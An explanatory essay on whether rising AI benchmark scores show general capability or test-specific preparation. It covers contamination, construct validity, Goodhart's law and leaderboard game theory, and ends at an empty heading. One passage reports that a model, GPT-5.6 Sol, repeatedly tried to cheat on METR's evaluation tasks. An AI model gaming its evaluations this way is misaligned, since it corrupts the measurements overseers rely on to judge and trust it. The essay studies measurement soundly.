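# When rising AI benchmark scores show general capability and when they show adaptation to the test

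## What a rising score can mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school math word problems. The model writes a short answer to each problem, a program checks it against the key, and the score is the share of answers that match exactly. Other benchmarks consist of science exam questions, or of bugs in real software that the model has to fix. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, customers and governments use them to judge how good the model is and how fast the field is moving.

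Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research as well as measuring its progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two examples. In 1987, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's first speech-to-text benchmark showed that the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and the field turned to deep learning, the technique behind today's systems.

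People mostly care how a model scores on word problems or labelled photographs because they want to know what else it can do. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can test an AI system on every input it might receive. A benchmark is a substitute for that test, and a good one shares enough of the structure of real use to predict how the system will perform there. ImageNet's categories covered a small part of what people wanted from computer vision, but researchers took a high score as a sign that a model could handle other images and other tasks.

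A system's outside performance is how well it does on tasks that are not in the benchmark and that nobody built to resemble it. A criterion is one measure of outside performance that researchers check a benchmark against, such as the share of a model's software repairs that the software's maintainers accept. Inferring outside performance from a score is a large step. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare it to a children's story about a museum that claims to display everything in the world, where a visitor opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They argue that a finite collection of tasks from one setting cannot represent general ability, however useful it may be for narrower purposes.

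Besides the tasks, a score depends on the grader, the rules on what developers may submit and report, and the harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and budget used to run the model. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes an extreme case, METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tests AI models before release and estimates the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly tried to cheat on the tasks. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, about 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

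### Two readings of one rise

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 70% in a year. The capability reading is that the rise comes mainly from greater general capability, which is whatever raises a system's performance across many different tasks at once. The adaptation reading is that it comes mainly from developers and models adjusting to that benchmark through benchmark-specific preparation, which is training or tuning that raises the score on one benchmark and little else.

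The crudest form of preparation for a benchmark is contamination, the presence of its questions or answers in the training data. A developer can put them there on purpose, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats as the most direct kind of benchmark gaming. But developers train large models on vast amounts of internet text, where benchmark questions circulate, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) considers contamination likely even when everyone acts in good faith.

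Training on the test task means training a model on material like the benchmark's tasks, such as thousands of new word problems in the style of GSM8K, but on none of its actual questions. In the essay *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Koyejo says that this is not cheating but that it still distorts comparisons between models whose developers did different amounts of it.

Selection can also adapt models to a benchmark, even without special training data. When a whole field works on one benchmark, researchers keep the methods that raise the score and drop the others, so the remaining methods suit that benchmark in particular. Bean and colleagues liken this to overusing a validation set, the questions developers use to compare versions of a model before the final test. A model can also adapt without anyone intending it. Nguyen gives the example of image classifiers that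 recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach because they had picked up on the background. He concludes that a high score indicates broader ability only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concept the benchmark's makers had in mind.

OpenAI has interpreted rising scores on a benchmark it had promoted as adaptation to the test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that OpenAI curated in 2024, became the standard test of coding, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. According to Notes from the Circus, the company had found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem, and it concluded that gains "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". It recommended a successor, SWE-bench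 Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July after finding roughly 30% of the tasks broken. In the eight months before the withdrawal, frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. Some of those 57 points surely reflect greater capability, but it is impossible to tell how many from the score alone.

Looking at many benchmarks at once only partly helps to distinguish general capability from adaptation to the test. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers two possible explanations without choosing between them. One is a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind much of the shared variation. The other is that companies work on each domain separately, for example by buying training data for each, and make sure that every release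 shows gains in all of them. Data bought for a coding test may well make a model better at coding, but the second explanation gives less reason to expect gains on tasks for which no company has bought data.

People who attribute rising scores to adaptation sometimes say that AI development has reached an equilibrium with a measurement system, meaning that training, selection and reporting have settled around one test. Game theorists use the word more narrowly, for a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, as *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) defines it. Showing that kind of equilibrium would require naming the players, saying what each wants, and establishing that no developer could do better by, for instance, preparing less for the test. A field can settle around a test through habit and imitation even when some developer could gain from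 a change. A game-theoretic equilibrium could also consist of every developer working on general capability.

Machine-learning theory has a concept closer to the loose sense. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best choice on the data that its own use brings about. Formally, θ* is stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all models θ, where D(θ*) is the distribution of data that appears once people act on θ*. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes this theory from models built on utility functions because it assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model, rather than starting from what each participant wants. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers because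 the data that people collect there never contradict the model, even though a better one may exist. This work is not about benchmarks, but the same warning seems to apply. While a field stays settled around a test, agreement between the test and the outside world may persist, but it does not show what the score consists of.

### A simple model of gains

Some arithmetic makes this precise. Put everything on a standardised scale, for instance in units of the spread among models at a fixed date, so that 10 on the benchmark and 10 outside it are comparable. Then let

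score gain = gain in general capability + gain in benchmark-specific preparation

outside gain = gain in general capability + other influences

Other influences are factors that change outside performance without changing the benchmark score, such as better tools around the model or users who have learned to work with it. The carry-over ratio is the gain in outside performance divided by the gain in benchmark score over the same period. In the example below, other influences are zero.

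| | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|
| Score gain | 10 | 10 |
| of which general capability | 8 | 3 |
| of which preparation | 2 | 7 |
| Outside gain | 8 | 3 |
| Carry-over ratio | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Forecast of the outside gain from period one's ratio | | 8 |

In period one, an analyst sees a rise of 10 on the benchmark and a rise of 8 outside it. When the benchmark rises by 10 again in period two, the analyst forecasts another outside gain of 8, but the actual gain is 3. With other influences at zero, the carry-over ratio is the share of the score gain that is capability. That share fell from 0.8 to 0.3, so the forecast is too high by 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5. The analyst could not have detected the fall from benchmark scores alone, because they rose by 10 in both periods.

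A benchmark can therefore predict gains in general capability very well even if part of each score gain comes from preparation for the test, as long as that part stays a constant share of the gain. If every period looked like period one, in which a fifth of the gain was preparation, multiplying each score gain by 0.8 would always give the gain in capability. If four fifths of each gain were preparation, multiplying by 0.2 would work just as well.

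For the same reason, a correct forecast does not prove that the score measures capability alone. Suppose one forecaster thinks it does and attributes the ratio of 0.8 to the ordinary difficulties of real work, while another thinks a fifth of the gain comes from preparation. Both forecast 8 for period one. They disagree only about what happens when developers prepare harder, so data from a period when developers did not prepare harder cannot show who is right. Distinguishing the two views requires either a period in which the mix of capability and preparation changed or an experiment that holds preparation fixed.

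A low carry-over ratio does not prove adaptation either. If a score gain of 10 is all capability and other influences on the outside measure are −2, the outside gain is also 8. The analyst has to estimate three unknowns from two observed numbers. The equations also assume that a unit of capability moves the benchmark and the outside measure equally, which standardising the scales does not guarantee. If real work responds half as strongly to capability as the test does, the ratio is 0.5 even with no preparation. A fall in the ratio over time is better evidence than a low ratio at one date, provided that other influences and the responsiveness of real work have stayed about the same.

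In the model, training is classified by its effect, whatever the developer intended. If a developer spends heavily on material that resembles a coding benchmark, and the AI system becomes better at all sorts of coding and reasoning as a result, that part of the gain counts as general capability. A large budget for test-like material therefore does not by itself show how large the preparation term is.

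The choice of criterion matters as much as the arithmetic, because predicting one criterion that benefits from the same preparation does not show generality. Suppose the 7 units of preparation in period two were practice at one question format, and the analyst's criterion is a second exam in the same format. The score on the second exam rises by 3 + 7 = 10, so the carry-over ratio is 1.0, but performance on tasks in other formats rises by 3.

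There is some evidence that how similarly two benchmarks rank models depends more on whether they share a score format than on whether they claim to measure the same concept. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that no longer separated the models or had formatting trouble, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a key, and free answers that another language model judges. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), they used a regression to predict similar rankings from both shared format and shared concept. Shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they classified formats only as model-judged or not, the coefficient for format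 was 0.526 and the one for concept was no longer positive.

This result concerns rankings of models, and gains over time could behave differently. A shared format may also reward a real skill, such as writing clearly for a judge, so the finding does not show that any developer prepared for the benchmarks. It does show that two benchmarks can agree for reasons unrelated to the ability they are meant to measure, so agreement with one similar criterion is weak support for a claim of generality. Supporting that claim requires criteria that differ in format, subject and setting. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) similarly argues that generality means broad and reliable performance across many tasks.

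### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a trait like personality directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues apply the concept to benchmarks by separating three elements. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Construct validity depends on how well the task and the metric represent the phenomenon.

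Construct validity has several components, and a benchmark can have one without another. Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon. Questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition without calculators, use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them would not predict how a model handles large numbers. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that played no part in producing it, and the carry-over ratio is one way to track this for score gains. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they differ from those of tests of different things.

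Poor discriminant validity can make a score misleading even when no one has prepared the model for the test. BBQ, for example, is a benchmark of social bias. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more similarly to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. A rise in BBQ accuracy could therefore reflect a real gain in general capability but be weak evidence of any change in bias.

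Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and had 29 experts review the 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence for construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. This count is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. A comparison with a more realistic setting, the nearest thing to a check on performance outside the benchmark, appeared in 31.2% of the articles. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

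These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences. The larger limitation for the present question is that the evidence authors give when they introduce a benchmark describes it in the model's period one, before anyone has had reason to prepare for it.

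### Order, level and size of gain

People use scores to support claims about order (model A is better than model B), level (model A is good enough for this job) and the size of a gain (model A's successor improved by this much). Each kind of claim can be right while the others are wrong. For example, two models might score 50 and 45 on general capability alone. If test preparation adds 10 points to each, they score 60 and 55, so the order is right but both levels are 10 points too high. If preparation instead adds 20 points to the weaker model's score, that model scores 65 and the order is wrong. If the stronger model's successor has a general capability of 58 and still gets 10 points from preparation, the score rises from 60 to 68. The gain of 8 is then correct, although both levels are still 10 points too high.

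The claims need different evidence. To test a claim about how models rank, one can give the same models new questions and see whether the ranking holds, or equalise their preparation and compare them again. A claim about a model's level of ability requires measured success at the job itself, or at something very close to it. A claim about the size of a gain requires measurements from outside the benchmark on at least two dates, and a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts.

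Koyejo thinks much of the disagreement over benchmarks comes from confusing such claims. He contrasts a compass, which guides progress, with a certificate, which vouches that a system is ready for use. A compass only needs to point in the right direction, so a benchmark can serve as one even when its scores are badly inflated. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, for example, scores fell but the order of the models hardly changed. A certificate needs scores whose level is meaningful. In interviews that Koyejo cites, Hardy and colleagues found that practitioners everywhere used benchmarks to compare models, but those working in products and policy often found the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. Defenders of benchmarks mostly think of them as compasses and critics mostly think of them as certificates, so both are right on Koyejo's account.

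Errors in the two uses also harm different people. A developer who follows a misleading compass wastes a training run but can recover. A wrong certificate exposes people who had no part in the measurement to a system that was not ready. A company can run a pilot before it commits, but regulators often cannot, and regulators also face developers who optimise for whatever threshold the rule sets. Koyejo does not treat the compass as safe either, because unequal preparation across developers directly distorts the ranking.

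A developer choosing between two training methods only needs to know which one scores higher. Someone using this year's gain to forecast what next year's models will do at work also needs to know how large it is. Interpreting its size involves a problem of scale that would exist even if nobody prepared for the test.

Most benchmark scores lie between 0% and 100%, and a gain of ten points near either end represents a different amount of improvement than it does in the middle. Going from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 85% to 95% eliminates two thirds. Statisticians often convert such scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which has no upper limit. On that scale, the step from 85% to 95% is about three times the step from 50% to 60%. Once a model scores 100%, the benchmark cannot measure further gains, and Koyejo cites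 a 2026 study in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models. Scores can also jump suddenly when models acquire a skill that many questions require. If sixty similar problems all depend on one such skill, the size of the jump depends on how many of these problems the benchmark's makers happened to include.

Epoch AI tries to get around this with an index that combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. The index has no maximum, and Epoch set its arbitrary units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch considers the slope of the index over time meaningless in itself, but treats a change in the slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. That interpretation depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to convert accuracy into capability. A different curve could keep every model in the same order but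 stretch one part of the scale, which might make an apparent acceleration disappear. Combining benchmarks also does not eliminate the effects of preparing for them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks without making them better across the board.

The ceiling can also inflate the carry-over ratio and hide adaptation. Suppose scores on a benchmark are already near the maximum, so the raw score rises by only 4 points while outside performance rises by 8. The ratio is 2, which looks like the opposite of adaptation, but it would still be 2 if all 4 points came from preparation for the test.

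## What theory says when developers train for the test

Choosing the model with the highest score favours capable models, but it also favours models whose developers prepared hard for the test. A short formula gives the balance between the two. Write each model's score as

score = capability + preparation

and measure both terms as deviations from the average model, so that each has a mean of zero. If the two are independent and have normal (bell-shaped) distributions across models, the expected capability of a model with score s is

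s × Var(capability) / (Var(capability) + Var(preparation)).

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, so the fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from capability. If capability has a variance of 9 and preparation a variance of 1, the fraction is 9/10, and a model that scores 10 points above average has an expected capability 9 points above average. If some developers then begin to prepare much harder than others, and the variance of preparation rises to 9, the fraction falls to 9/18, and a model that scores 10 points above average has an expected capability only 5 points above average.

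Only differences in preparation between developers affect the fraction. If every developer added the same amount, all scores would rise together, each model would keep its distance from the average, and the fraction would stay at 0.9. But the carry-over ratio would fall, because scores would have risen without any gain in capability. The formula helps compare models at one date, but the fraction can stay high while the link between score gains and capability gains weakens.

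Unequal preparation can also raise the best score in the field, the number that charts of AI progress usually show. The table shows results for 100 models as the variance of preparation rises from 1 to 9 and the distribution of capabilities stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of capability | 9 | 9 |
| Variance of preparation | 1 | 9 |
| Share of the spread due to capability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
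| Expected best score among 100 models | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Expected capability of the model with the best score | 7.1 | 5.3 |

The record rises by 2.7 points even though the models as a group have not changed, and the new record holder is on average 1.8 points less capable than the old one.

Scores are also a worse guide to capability near the top of the ranking. When capability has a variance of 9 and preparation a variance of 1, the correlation between score and capability is 0.95 across all models but 0.68 among the top 1%. When both variances are 9, it is 0.71 across all models and 0.30 among the top 1%. Models at the top have similar scores, so chance differences in preparation account for more of their order. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that this correlation approaches zero as the score cutoff rises, even though expected capability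 keeps increasing. They call this case "benign" because models with higher scores are still more capable on average.

Capability and preparation may not be independent. The richest developers could have both the most capable models and the largest budgets for preparation, or weaker developers could prepare harder to catch up. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for very high scores the fraction becomes

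(Var(capability) + Cov) / (Var(capability) + Var(preparation) + 2 × Cov),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. With variances of 9 and 1, a covariance of 2 lowers the fraction from 0.9 to 11/14, or 0.79. A covariance of −2 raises it to 7/6, so a high score would understate the model's capability.

### When a few developers prepare far more than the rest

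Normal distributions make extreme values very rare. Preparation might instead have a heavy tail, with a few developers preparing vastly more than everyone else. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens under several distributions of the gap between a measure and the goal behind it. Here, that gap is the preparation term.

In the first case, the goal varies evenly between 0 and 1. If the gap between score and goal follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected goal rises with the score up to a point and then stays flat. If the gap follows a power law, whose tail is heavier still, the expected goal rises at first and then falls back towards the average of all candidates, so score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

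The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. If the probability density of preparation falls as x^(−β), developers whose preparation exceeds x exceed it by an average of x/(β − 2). With β = 4, the average excess is half of x. Suppose two models both score at least 10. If the first has capability 1, it needs preparation of at least 9, so its expected preparation is 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 and its expected score is 14.5. If the second has capability 0, it needs preparation of at least 10, so its expected preparation and expected score are both 15. The less capable model therefore has the higher expected score.

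Among top scorers, the correlation between score and capability depends on how heavy the tail of preparation is relative to the tail of capability. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, where both follow power laws, the correlation approaches 1 if capability has the heavier tail, because an extreme score then almost always comes from extreme capability. The correlation becomes negative if preparation has the heavier tail.

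A high overall correlation offers little protection in the bad cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal may become counterproductive when used to select fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. A benchmark could therefore correlate well with capability across a wide range of ordinary models and still fail as a measure of frontier models.

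The outcome can be worse when the gap and the goal are dependent. In an example that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, extreme gaps occur with low values of the goal, and the expected goal falls to its minimum as the score threshold rises. These proofs show what can happen, but neither paper measures the tail of preparation on an actual benchmark. Most scores also stop at 100%, so preparation cannot have an unlimited tail on the raw scale. The heavy-tailed cases give more reason to distrust outliers, such as a small model that suddenly beats much larger ones, than to expect leaderboards in general to behave this way.

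### Four versions of Goodhart's law

These results are mathematical versions of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

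In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. The variant is modeled by treating the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, as in the selection formula above. Noise with heavier tails changes how bad the outcome gets, but the cause is still selection for the error.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that exists over the ordinary range no longer holds at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. Similarly, a maths benchmark might track reasoning only up to a score of 95% if the answer key is wrong for the remaining 5% of questions.

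In the causal variant, an intervention changes the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose students' results on two tests are correlated, partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that source of agreement disappears, and the correlation is likely to fall, even though the students may be better off.

In the adversarial variant, people respond to the measure in ways that serve their own goals. The standard example is a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. The variant applies to developers if they have their own reasons to care about the score and some way to raise it besides raising capability, even if they are not hostile or dishonest.

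*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics offers a correction. On a benchmark, the evaluator multiplies each score by the fraction of the spread in scores that comes from capability. This requires an up-to-date estimate of that fraction. If the fraction fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and the evaluator kept using 0.9, a model scoring 10 would be credited with 9 points instead of 5. The fraction falls when some developers respond to incentives more than others, so predicting it requires an account of what developers gain from preparing for the test and what they give up to do it.

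### The leaderboard as a game

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models benchmarking as a game between a benchmark designer and competing developers. The designer first sets the evaluation rules. The developers then all choose at the same time how much benchmark-specific preparation to do.

Each developer has one model, whose capability θ is fixed during the game. The developers know every model's θ, but the designer does not. A model with capability θ and preparation e gets the score v(θ, e), which lies between 0 and 1. The leaderboard ranks the models by score, and the developer in rank r receives a reward R_r, which stands for benefits like customers and publicity. A developer's payoff is this reward minus the cost of preparation, c(e). Each additional unit of preparation costs at least as much as the one before.

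Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about the score function:

- With equal preparation, a more capable model scores higher.
- Preparation never lowers a score, but it has diminishing returns, and the score eventually levels off.
- To reach a given score, a weaker model needs more preparation than a stronger one, and this handicap does not shrink as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues look for pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in which no developer can gain by deviating alone and none chooses at random. They first show that in any such equilibrium the leaderboard ranks the models by capability, apart from possible ties. Suppose a weaker model ranked above a stronger one. By the third assumption, the stronger model's developer could match the weaker model's score with no more extra preparation than the weaker model's developer would save by dropping to the stronger model's score.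 That extra preparation would also cost no more than the drop would save. If the higher place is worth the cost to the weaker model's developer, it must be worth it to the stronger model's developer too, so at least one of them would want to change how much it prepares.

The second result is that nobody prepares in a pure equilibrium. The developer in last place gets the last-place reward whatever happens, so preparation is a waste of money and the developer stops. The developer in the place above can then stop as well without falling behind, and the same reasoning continues up to first place. (This assumes that the leaderboard does not break ties in favour of the weaker model.)

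That leaves only one candidate for an equilibrium, and it survives only if no developer wants to start preparing. Let e_r be the smallest amount of preparation with which the model in rank r could overtake the model just above it when nobody else prepares. If

c(e_r) < R_(r−1) − R_r

for any rank r, then overtaking costs less than it gains, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

Suppose a developer gains 10 from first place or 4 from second, and loses 1 for each unit of preparation. The weaker of two models needs slightly more than 5 units to overtake the stronger one. Moving up to first place gains its developer 6, so it prepares. The stronger model's developer responds with 2 units and retakes the lead. The weaker model would now need more than 7 units to get ahead, which exceeds the gain of 6, so its developer gives up. The stronger model's developer no longer needs its 2 units and drops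 them, which gives the weaker model's developer a reason to prepare again.

Chen and colleagues' formal condition implies that large gaps between neighbouring rewards cause this kind of arms race, especially where models are close together and overtaking takes little effort. In one passage they instead attribute it to "sufficiently flat" rewards, but if every rank earned the same reward, no developer would have a reason to prepare for the test, and the equilibrium would be safe. In a winner-take-all contest the pressure is concentrated at first place, and in a contest that rewards the top ten equally it is concentrated around tenth. Models cluster closely on old benchmarks that most of them have nearly mastered, and on very hard new ones where all of them do badly.

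In a pure equilibrium of this game, developers do no preparation of their own for the benchmark, and heavy preparation is a sign that no such equilibrium exists. This is almost the opposite of the loose sense of "equilibrium", in which developers have settled into preparing for a benchmark.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks induce games without an equilibrium. They prove this only for cases where the gain from overtaking a rival exceeds its cost, and they do not estimate what a higher rank is worth to any real developer. The proof also covers only pure strategies. Many contests in which narrowly outbidding a rival wins the prize still have an equilibrium in which players choose their bids at random. If developers did the same, a weaker model could sometimes rank above a stronger one.

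The assumptions fit training on the test task better than they fit contamination. A developer with the answer key can bring a weak model to 100% with about as little effort as a strong one. The weaker model's disadvantage then shrinks near the top of the scale, which violates the third assumption, so the guarantee about the order no longer applies.

### Tuning every model before the test

The designer in this game can only train every submitted model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Earlier experiments found that such tuning makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Chen and colleagues examine how it affects incentives.

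Tuning moves every model up its own curve to a point where further preparation adds less, so a developer who wants to overtake has to close the handicap at a higher score. By the third assumption, the handicap there is at least as large as before, so tuning never makes overtaking easier. Whether it makes overtaking harder depends on the curves. In the example above, the weaker model's handicap is about 5 units at every score, so no amount of tuning would raise it. If tuning did raise the handicap to 7 units, overtaking would take 7 units of preparation for a gain worth 6. Doing no further preparation would then be the only pure equilibrium, and the ranking would follow capability.

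Chen and colleagues tested their assumptions on five sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, treating size as a stand-in for capability. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples on material from Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to each model's accuracy. If no model has been tuned, 18 additional steps (144 examples) on a single model are enough to change the ranking, but after every model has been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing it takes at least 384,668 additional steps.

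The second number is an extrapolation to about 128 times the length of the longest training run in the experiment. Near the top of a flattening curve, a tiny error in predicted accuracy causes a huge error in the predicted number of steps. The number supports the claim that overtaking came to require far more training, but its exact value is unreliable.

Much less tuning might be enough. For the pair of models that is hardest to stabilise, Chen and colleagues assume that the higher rank is worth 1,000 steps of training and estimate that about 4 steps of tuning would deter the weaker model's developer. The estimate uses the same fitted curves and holds only up to a constant factor.

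The assumptions held on most of the eight other benchmarks Chen and colleagues tried, with some anomalies. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts, the smaller models could not catch up with the larger ones however long they trained, so no developer would have a reason to prepare for the test. Chen and colleagues expect rival companies' models to be closer in capability than the five Qwen models in the experiment. Rival companies also differ in how much they have already prepared, whereas the experiment treats the five models as roughly equally prepared.

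On a leaderboard that combines many datasets, the effort needed to overtake rivals also depends on how the designer combines them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many datasets a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it in first place. For BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks, it uses the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for 4,507 models. If the leaderboard ranks by average score, the median model needs to train on 13 of the tasks. If it ranks by mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats, the median model needs 22. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with 57 subjects, the numbers are 16 and 44.5, based on 22 models. The calculation assumes that training on one task doesn't change results on the others. The models competing for first place are already near the top, so they would presumably need fewer tasks than the median model.

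The designer has to pay for tuning and needs enough access to train every model, which many companies do not give. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a score after tuning partly reflects how well a model adapts during the evaluation, rather than how well it handles a task it has not practised. A buyer who plans to use a model without tuning it may care more about the untuned score.

### Private and random tasks

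The leaderboard game holds capability fixed, so it cannot show which abilities a benchmark leads developers to build. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a game in which a single developer chooses the whole model. The set F contains all tasks that matter to society, each weighted by how much it matters. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others, for instance from in-house tests.

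Suppose F consists of mathematics, coding and medical advice in Swahili, and the evaluator has tests only for mathematics and coding. If the evaluator publishes those tests as a fixed benchmark, the model's performance on medical advice in Swahili has no effect on the developer's reward. A developer who can improve coding even slightly by neglecting medical advice in Swahili will do so. This can happen without contamination, because the developer may train only on new coding problems and still neglect the medical advice.

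Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves out part of F. Their proof uses an omitted task that matters a great deal and on which the model that wins the published test is not the best. This is a worst case, and the harm is smaller if abilities improve together. If whatever improves coding also improves medical advice in Swahili, a developer who thinks only about coding may still build the model society wanted. The harm from a fixed benchmark therefore depends on how far gains carry over to other tasks, which cannot be determined from the theorem.

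Their remedy is to keep the tasks private and draw one at random after the developer has committed to a model. The developer then does best by maximising average performance, weighting each task by how likely it seems to come up. A developer who thinks the evaluator might have a test of medical advice in Swahili has a reason to improve the model's performance on it, even if no such test exists. Random private tasks can therefore create incentives to develop abilities that the evaluator does not know how to measure.

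The size of the benefit depends on the developer's beliefs about the test. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss from the developer's choice, compared with the best possible model (the regret), is at most 4B times the total variation distance between those beliefs and the weights that society gives the tasks. B is the largest possible difference between two models on any single task, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only mathematics and coding has no more reason to work on Swahili than if the test were published.

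A score from one task is also very noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, averaging over 100 tasks from a large pool reduces the standard error to about 0.04, which might be good enough for a leaderboard. But if the developer sees the tasks after each round, every additional task reveals more about what the evaluator tests.

Truong and colleagues model this leak as Bayesian learning. The developer starts with beliefs that match society's weights and treats them as worth |F| observations, where |F| is the number of tasks in F. After m observed tasks, the observations have a weight of m/(m + |F|) in the developer's beliefs and the starting beliefs have the rest. This gives the bound

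regret ≤ 4Bm / (m + |F|).

The regret can never exceed B, the largest difference possible on any task, so the bound is informative only while 4m is less than m + |F|, or while m is below a third of |F|. With 1,200 tasks in F and 20 drawn each week, it becomes uninformative after 20 weeks. A tighter version of the argument replaces the 4 with a 2, which extends the limit to m = |F|, but a leaderboard that keeps running passes that point too. The bound also depends on how firmly the developer holds the starting beliefs. Truong and colleagues state the theorem with those beliefs weighted as one observation in total, but their proof weights them as |F| observations. With a weight of one, the bound would be uninformative after the first task.

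An upper bound does not show that the regret actually grows, so Truong and colleagues ran a simulation with 400 tasks, derived from the results of 48 AI systems on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator knew only tasks that drew on four of them. The regret kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator sampled more tasks per round. However, the simulation assumes the trade-off that makes narrow training harmful, since every model has a fixed total amount of skill and can get better at one thing only by getting worse at another.

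New questions of the same kind do not stop the leak, because the developer is learning which kinds of task the test includes. The evaluator has to change the mix, for instance by following up on users' complaints about failures the test missed. When the simulated evaluator did this, regret peaked and then declined, and faster correction allowed more tasks per round. Real evaluators may be slow to correct the mix. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public evaluation project at Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work.

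### What a correct ranking leaves open

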